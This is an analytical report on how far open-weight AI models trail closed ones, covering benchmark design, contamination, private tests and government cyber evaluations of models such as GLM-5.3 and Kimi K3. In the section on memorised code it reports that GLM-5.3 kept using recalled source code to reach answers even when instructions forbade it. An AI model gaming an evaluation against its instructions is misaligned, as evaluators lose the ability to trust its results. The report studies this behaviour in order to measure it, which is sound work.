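On some coding tests, the forecast of a zero gap came true early. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among all models when Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October, scoring 67%, according to IT之家, and Moonshot AI published the weights on 4 November. But the same model scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard reasoning and knowledge questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where models work through scientific problems on a computer, it scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Coding results alone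 would therefore suggest that open-weight models had caught up, even though the closed leader succeeded almost twice as often on the science test.

The measured gap can change suddenly when the tests change. In version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis released on 28 October, put 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are hidden from developers and gave more weight to long practical tasks. The gap grew to 12 points, although nobody had released a new model in between. That figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still a week from release. The best model that people could already download scored 32 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

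### Does each era need its own benchmarks?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that plotting a single trend over several years is a mistake. In their account, people design a benchmark to separate current models, developers improve their models until nearly all of them score well, and the field moves on to harder tests. A 2023 test therefore cannot separate 2026 models, and 2023 models score near zero on a 2026 test.

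They therefore split the history into three eras, each with its own tests: early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and agentic work (from 2025), in which models carry out long tasks with software tools. They set the era's best result on each test to 100, scored the other models relative to it, and averaged the scores, weighting each test equally. They ran most of the tests themselves.

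In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B, the first open-weight model to come near it, scored 39.9. The tests included school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B closed this gap in July 2024, almost 20 months after GPT-3.5 reached the public in ChatGPT. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 had also matched the era's last leader, GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5.

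OpenAI opened the second era in September 2024 with o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, released four months later, trailed it by only 12.1 points, and R1's May 2025 update closed the gap eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. The third era began in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed 4.8 months later. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

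By their account, open-weight models catch up when the leaders have exhausted one way of improving, and fall behind again when a leader finds another. The tie that Epoch AI found in the summer of 2024 fits this pattern, since it ended when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The measured gap will therefore be small shortly before a breakthrough and large just after one, a variation that a single average does not show.

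The reported halving of the gap rests on three numbers, and the last depends on which model starts the third era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released less than three weeks later, scored higher on their tests. An open-weight model, GLM-5.2, took six months to pass GPT-5.2's score. Measured that way, the gap fell from eight and a half months to six, a reduction of less than a third.

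These figures also measure the time taken to match the first strong model of each era, and by then the leaders have released newer ones. Cloutier and colleagues count a new frontier model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing each era's catch-up time by its release interval gives about 2.8, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. By this measure, open-weight developers were two to three releases behind in 2024 and still are.

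Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. They attribute the mismatch partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the tests, because developers can train a model on exercises that closely imitate a public benchmark.

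## Why do private tests show a longer lag than public ones?

The questions in a public benchmark are available online, so they may end up in a model's training data. On a private benchmark, the tester holds back the questions or the answers. In a 2026 comparison from WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

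Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 is four months, close to the public figure. If the private figure is more accurate, defenders have about twice as long to prepare for a capability before anyone can download a model that has it. The public figure is too short if open-weight developers have trained on leaked questions, and the private figure is too long if testers run open-weight models badly on private tests.

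### Nine public benchmarks and eight private ones

The WeirdML team used threshold crossing to measure about 110 lags. The public tests included GPQA Diamond, MMLU and Terminal-Bench. The private ones included FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), two editions of the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, and METR's time horizons.

Measuring lag by threshold crossing gives longer figures for both public and private tests than looking back from each model's top score would. It gives Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, a lag of about ten months, although the team agrees that the model was less than ten months behind. The method cannot explain the difference between public and private tests, because the team used it for both.

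The lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown on both public and private tests. This contradicts Cloutier and colleagues, who reported that catch-up times had halved. The evidence for the growth is no stronger than the evidence for the halving, because the 110 lags are spread over 17 benchmarks and about three years, so few fall in any one season.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 decided which marks to discard because some models had not been tested. The team overruled it several times, always to keep a lag it had discarded.

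A bigger problem is that the public and private tests also differ in who runs them. Each private test is run by a single organisation, while several of the public ones, such as MMLU, collect scores that developers reported for their own models. Developers can choose flattering settings, so a follower may look closer to the leader than it is. The team audited all 17 benchmarks and found only six on which one independent tester had run every model in a comparable way. Three were public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics contest) and three private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons).

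### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), avoids the problem of self-reported scores by running every model itself. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

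CAISI then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rates it the most capable Chinese model at its release. It scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software bugs, it scored 56.2% and GPT-5 scored 63.0%. Neither announcement gives a lag in months.

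The eight-month lag comes from CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI describes two of the evaluation's nine benchmarks as held-out. One is PortBench, which CAISI built. It tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other is a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI-2, meaning the puzzles are not public but a few outside companies may have seen them.

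| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | Not given | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
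| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

DeepSeek's technical report implied a lag of about two months, because it put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI's scores support that comparison on six of the nine tests, those from SWE-bench Verified down, where V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. On the other three, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. The estimates of two and eight months therefore differ mostly because of which tests are counted.

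### Is CAISI a neutral judge?

There are grounds to suspect that CAISI might choose tests on which Chinese models do badly. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and to assess the state of international competition in AI. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates".

CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This rules out dropping a test because DeepSeek did well on it, but CAISI could still have picked tests on which American models were likely to do better.

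The weighting of the tests also affects the measured lag. Because CAISI weights its five subjects equally, the single hacking test and the single abstract-reasoning test each count as much as the three mathematics contests combined. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by about 5 points in a simple average of the nine tests, and by about 8 when the five subjects count equally. CAISI's choice is defensible, since three similar contests on which every model scores at least 90% shouldn't decide the result, but a different reasonable choice would give a shorter lag.

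CAISI scores ARC-AGI-2 by taking a plain average across tasks, which differs from the official method. It gave GPT-5.5 79%, while the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gave it 85%. The 46% for V4 Pro can therefore be compared with CAISI's other scores on the benchmark but not with the official leaderboard.

But CAISI has also published findings that fit poorly with Lutnick's position. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests. On five of seven tests, it also cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose as the closest match. According to the 2025 report, DeepSeek's models had been more expensive than comparable American ones.

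The eight-month figure dates from spring 2026, before the release of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute examined Kimi K3 in July, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

### Version 5 of the Intelligence Index

The October 2026 overhaul of the Intelligence Index widened the gap between the best closed and open-weight models from 3 points to 12, which looks like a clean experiment. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already said in early September that it was adding private test sets "to prevent gaming". In the next revision, it replaced a banking simulation with 657 business workflows that the software company Zapier keeps private.

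Artificial Analysis's published weights for version 5 of its index show that secrecy is only part of the explanation. The private 60% of the index consists of long business projects (15%), Zapier's workflows (5%), FrontierCode 2.0 coding tasks (15%), hard physics problems (10%) and a factual quiz (15%). The other 40% is public and includes the two tests on which Kimi K3.1 Pro did noticeably badly.

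Kimi trailed Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader, by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10% and so accounts for about 3 points of the 12-point gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15%, Kimi trailed the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, by 29 points. Opus 5.5 scored no higher than Astra, so this test adds at most 4.4 points. Together, these two public tests may account for more than half of the gap.

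Open-weight models did fairly well on the private FrontierCode 2.0 test. Its 132 tasks come from real open-source projects, and a model gets no credit for a change that fails any essential check, even if the code runs. IT之家 reports scores of 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 25.7% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Opus 5.5 came first.

An earlier revision had a similar effect. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 60 points and Kimi K2.6 54. By June the company had moved to version 4.1, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same models 55 and 43. The gap doubled from 6 points to 12 without either model changing. Version 5 made the tests more private and put more weight on long practical tasks at the same time, so its results cannot show which change had the larger effect.

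### Leaked test questions

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score on that test overstates its ability. The WeirdML team suspects that open-weight developers don't fully filter benchmark questions out of their data, train towards the tests, or both.

In CAISI's table, the scores of GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, are very similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Both models are close to the leaders on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics contests but far behind on PortBench. If leaked questions had produced this pattern in V4 Pro, something similar would have to be true of GPT-5.4 mini. Carelessness specific to Chinese or open-weight developers therefore cannot fully explain the pattern.

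If contamination explained the difference, the gap should also be smaller wherever the questions are public, but it isn't always. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores little more than half as much as Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond. CAISI built its hacking test from challenges on a platform that Arizona State University developed and doesn't list it among its held-out tests, yet V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on it. Leaked questions probably raise some scores, but they are unlikely to explain most of the four-month difference.

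### Training towards the tests

A developer can also train a model on imitations of a benchmark's tasks without using the real questions. The model gets better at that kind of task, so its score overstates only how well it will do on other kinds.

The impressions of people who used Kimi K3 in its first weeks, though not measurements, also suggest a longer lag than the public scores imply. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares the usual benchmarks to take-home tests and calls the early technical verdict on the model "meh". In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. He put it at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six.

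Developers can prepare for public leaderboards in a similar way. On Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 reached first place on its coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July, the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Voters write their own questions, so a model can't memorise them, but a developer can train it to give the kind of answer that voters like.

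The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, also compares countries in this way. Journalists quoted its figure of a 2.7% lead for the best American model over the best Chinese one. A percentage is a poor way to express a difference in leaderboard ratings because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. Converting 2.7% into months would also require knowing how fast the top rating was rising.

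Private tests may have this problem too. Developers prefer to train on tasks whose answers a program can check, and test-makers prefer the same tasks. The WeirdML team therefore expects the gap on real work to be even larger than on private tests, though it calls this speculation.

### Third-party hosting

A Chinese developer can keep any private questions that testers send to its own API. To avoid this, some testers use a copy of the open-weight model hosted by another company that promises not to store the questions. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, all do this. Errors in the host's set-up that lower the model's score therefore lengthen the measured lag mainly on private tests.

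The error varies widely between hosts. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran open-weight models on its own machines, following each developer's instructions, and compared the results with those from companies that sell access to the same models. On a test of using software tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 37% on Artificial Analysis's machines and 22% with some hosts. On a set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 got half its proper score or less with the most restrictive hosts, because they cut off its answers before it had finished reasoning.

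Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists other causes, including quantization (storing the weights with less precision to save memory). Willison's *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025) described surprising differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics contest.

Poor hosting could therefore lengthen some lags considerably, but it cannot explain CAISI's result. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on rented chips and found no fault when it checked its set-up against DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score. With the same set-up, V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified and 44% on PortBench. Artificial Analysis also found that most companies hosting V4 Pro matched its reference scores.

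METR's results are more exposed to this error because METR uses outside hosts. It measured a time horizon of about an hour for Kimi K2 Thinking, roughly the same as for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. That lag agrees with the other private tests, but part of it could be due to a hosting error.

### Closed developers' access to private tests

Some private tests are less private for closed developers than for open ones. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and because a closed model runs only on its developer's servers, testers must send their questions there. If a closed developer trained on those questions, its models would reach each score too early and the measured lag would be too long. The WeirdML team raises this concern about its own data for FrontierMath and ARC-AGI.

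CAISI's two held-out tests allow a rough check of whether exposure to test questions inflated the closed models' scores. If it did, those models should lead by more on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles outside companies may have seen, than on PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself and had not yet described publicly in detail. Claude Opus 4.6 beats DeepSeek V4 Pro by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 16 on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 beats DeepSeek by 33 and 34. These results show no sign that exposure had much effect, though two tests on different subjects can't settle the question.

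### Weaker performance on unfamiliar tasks

Open-weight models may be worse at unfamiliar tasks. WeirdML's tasks are deliberately unusual, so a model has to study the data instead of applying a standard recipe. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier article about the benchmark, published in 2025, reports that open-weight models had still not matched OpenAI's o1 eleven months after o1-preview appeared. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 came closer but fell short. On the broader set of tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, the same update had already caught up with the first reasoning models.

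The two software tests in CAISI's table support the same conclusion. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs in well-known projects, a kind of task that developers have trained on heavily, while PortBench is an unfamiliar task. GPT-5.5 scored 3 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 scored 19 points lower, DeepSeek V4 Pro 30 and GPT-5.4 mini 32. The lower a model's overall CAISI rating, the more its score dropped, whether or not its weights were public, as one would expect if differences between models show up less on familiar tasks.

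Broad knowledge seems to be another weak point. In the July version of the factual quiz that now carries 15% of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 answered 46% correctly, up from 33% for Kimi K2.6. But its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted not knowing, was 51%, up from 39%, a fault that a mathematics contest wouldn't reveal.

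This evidence makes a real difference on unfamiliar work a more likely explanation than leaks, hosting errors or closed developers' access. It does not distinguish such a difference from the effects of training towards the tests, since a model drilled on familiar formats will also look weak on new ones. The distinction matters little to most users. The longer lag is the safer guide for tasks that differ from the standard benchmarks, while the shorter one is reasonable for bug fixes or contest mathematics.

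A more direct test for leaks would compare models' scores on public and private tasks of the same kind from one benchmark. AutomationBench has a public code repository as well as 657 tasks that Zapier keeps private. If open-weight models' scores fell more than closed models' scores from the public tasks to the private ones, leaked questions would be the most likely cause.

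## How far behind are open-weight models on cyber tasks?

In most 2026 estimates, the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The British and American governments, several companies and at least two research groups have tested for this lag, which makes hacking the best-measured of the dangerous capabilities. It is also easier to score than most, because a tester can build a practice network and see whether the model gets in.

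Estimates of how far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks disagree largely because the gap differs from skill to skill. One skill is finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker could use. Another is writing exploits, the code that uses those flaws. A model may be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits. It may also do both well but fail partway through an attack on a whole network, which takes dozens of steps.

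### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. It published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography. It grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security training, and eight usually take an expert with at least ten years' experience in the field.

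GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. Results were similar at every level of difficulty, although the expert level had only eight tasks, too few to say much. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Such limits can greatly change a score. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 hacking tasks, measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A low limit would hide part of the lag if extra tokens helped closed models more than open ones. AISI checked this by running all 96 of its tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still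 matched the same closed ones. Lyptus Research estimates the lag at about 5.7 months.

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

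DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the strongest hacking model even when it came out. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this network, outside AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

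AISI concludes that the gap has narrowed, because its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found lags of 6 to 10 months. The evidence for this is good on the short tasks but limited on the networks. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek show no sign of a shrinking score gap. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that in 2025 DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and GPT-5 scored 74%, a gap of 34 points. On CAISI's hacking test of May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 39 points behind GPT-5.5. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but Z.ai may have gained on the leaders while DeepSeek did not.

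AISI did not tune its software for the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. Its test networks have no staff or security software defending them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that completes an attack on one might still fail against a well-defended company.

### What the open-weight models cost to run

A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro.

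These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed. The per-task figures also leave out every task that any of the models sometimes failed, and those tend to be hard.

The price difference can make up for some of the lag. One run with Opus costs about as much as 70 with V4 Pro. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, if the runs are independent. Retrying is less useful for attacking a real company, where each failed attempt may alert somebody, than for defenders searching their own software for flaws, where failed attempts cost only money.

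### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI launched it and before the company released the weights. According to NIST, the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models.

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model to complete both of the networks AISI was then using, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten runs. Measured by first completion, the lag is only three months. But one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps completed is the better guide because it uses all ten runs, and by that measure Kimi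 K3 had closed only about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading US models.

The institutes also ran ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 vulnerabilities. Partial credit makes the score gap look smaller than the practical difference.

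NIST does not give Kimi K3's lag in months. CAISI could run only some tests because of how the model was hosted, and it based the overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, so that rating has a wide margin of error.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports the model's results on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attack scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the benchmark at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to solve one after its July launch. This suggests that open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed models in solving a first scenario. Kimi K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, Irregular's harder test of open-ended research on real targets.

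Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long operations than to knowledge of security. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation, since the model trailed by four months on short tasks and by almost seven on a long one.

### Why GLM-5.3 gets several different lags

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the US frontier on a combination of cyber benchmarks (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for the same model, using a version of the ECI restricted to cyber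 tests (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The individual test results vary even more.

| Test | Run by | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (detecting vulnerabilities) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (score with partial credit) | Z.ai | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench (complete exploits) | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
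| CyScenarioBench (scenarios solved at least once) | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, suggesting that GLM-5.3 has no lag in detecting vulnerabilities but a substantial one in exploiting them. Testers had seen the same split with GLM-5.2. When the security company Semgrep compared models on detecting a common type of access-control flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that balances missed flaws against false alarms, and the best Claude model scored 37%. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison nevertheless judged that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits.

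GLM-5.3 weakened that judgement within months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Anthropic in which the model almost matched Mythos Preview at writing complete exploits. The difference was six in 410 attempts, which chance could easily produce. Mythos Preview dates from April, so the result implies a lag of four to five months. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, but CAISI's estimate of four months is consistent with it.

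Open-weight models still clearly trail closed ones on long scenarios. GLM-5.3's three successes in 13 are the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports another closed-model result of 12 out of 12. An index that gives more weight to long operations will therefore show a longer lag than one based mainly on detection.

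The measured lag also depends on which closed models are compared. CAISI's comparison included US models that only vetted users can get, which lengthens the lag. Testers also tend to switch off the safeguards on closed models, as AISI and CAISI did in July, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Ordinary customers get a more restricted product. Users can remove safeguards once a model's weights are public, so GLM-5.3 may give someone without vetted access more hacking help than any closed model does, despite the measured lag.

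Some of the difference between CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates may come from the dates they counted back from. Six to seven months before October is March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview, whereas six to seven months before GLM-5.3's launch is January or February, when Opus 4.6 came out. Results on Anthropic's internal exploit-writing benchmark favour a match with the later models, since GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and Opus 4.6 on none. If Epoch AI counted back from October, the two estimates are only about a month apart.

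### Memorised code

A model can also score well on a hacking test because it remembers the software. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that remembers the original file can notice what has changed, which is easier than working out why unfamiliar code is unsafe. In some runs the remembered code gave an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made.

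This differs from ordinary contamination because the model only needs to have seen the software, not the test question. Cutting off internet access does not help, since the model has already memorized the code. Irregular's instructions did not forbid using remembered code in these runs. In a separate test, the instructions did forbid it, but GLM-5.3 still repeatedly reproduced such code and used it to reach correct answers.

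Memorised code makes a score a poor measure of how well a model would find flaws in private software. Its effect on the measured lag is less clear. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, and if they benefit equally, the measured lag is about right even though both scores are too high. If GLM-5.3 relies on memory more than closed models do, the true lag is longer than measured, but the 80% figure covers only GLM-5.3 and so can't settle this.

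Tests that require a working exploit are probably less exposed to this problem, because remembering a program does not give a model the code to attack it. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and other widely used software while working with Anthropic's researchers. Recall alone is unlikely to explain these discoveries, though the researchers' guidance may have helped.

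### Preparation time for defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before a similar open-weight model lets anyone search for the same flaws. The forward-looking lag is the time between defenders getting access to a closed model and the release of a similar open-weight model.

Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally, and Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced the model.

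Defenders evidently used some of the window, but these counts measure discoveries, not repairs. Each machine stays vulnerable until someone installs the fix, and attackers can also use published notices to learn where to look. Some of the June increase may come from people who used other models.

On exploit writing, the window lasted four to five months, from April until GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August. SC Media reports that Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. One benchmark doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is in that class overall, but a company that planned for six months would have had at least a month less.

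Further open-weight releases will not necessarily shorten the lag on cyber tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on general ability, but Moonshot AI cut hacking material from its training data, so the model's general lag does not reliably indicate its lag on cyber tasks.

### Why a steady lag does not predict how fast followers match a jump

AISI's four-to-seven-month figure is backward-looking, and the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in June all came out before Mythos Preview. AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will replicate the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

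The backward-looking lag predicts how long a follower will take to reach the leader's current level only while the frontier rises at a steady rate. In February, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of frontier models, measured at 80% reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, a closed model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as an open-weight model can. If a follower four months behind improves at the same rate, it will match today's leader in four months.

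Suppose a closed lab releases a model two doublings above the trend. The follower's backward-looking lag on that day is still four months. But four months later, the follower has reached only the level the trend predicted for the leader on the release date. It needs two more doublings to match the new model, which take another 9.4 months, for a total of more than 13 months.

Followers can also be faster than this if the jump came from a method they can copy. In May, AISI did not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. GLM-5.3's exploit-writing result suggests that open-weight developers matched part of the jump at about their usual speed, but its results on Irregular's long scenarios suggest they had not matched all of it by autumn.

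The lag will also become harder to measure. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's short-task suite, so once an open-weight model does the same, it will look level with the leading models even if they are much stronger. The Last Ones can measure only a little more improvement, since the most capable US models already complete an average of 28.5 of its 32 steps. Unless AISI adds harder networks, its estimate of the lag could fall towards zero while the real gap stays the same.

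## How far apart are the leading closed labs, counting unreleased models?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. No model since has led for even 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026 and finds that they led for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times. But OpenAI often overtook its own model, so the lead moved between companies much less often. Grouped by company, the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in September 2026 show nine changes up to June.

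| Company in the lead | Model that took the lead | Date | Days until another company took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
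| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |

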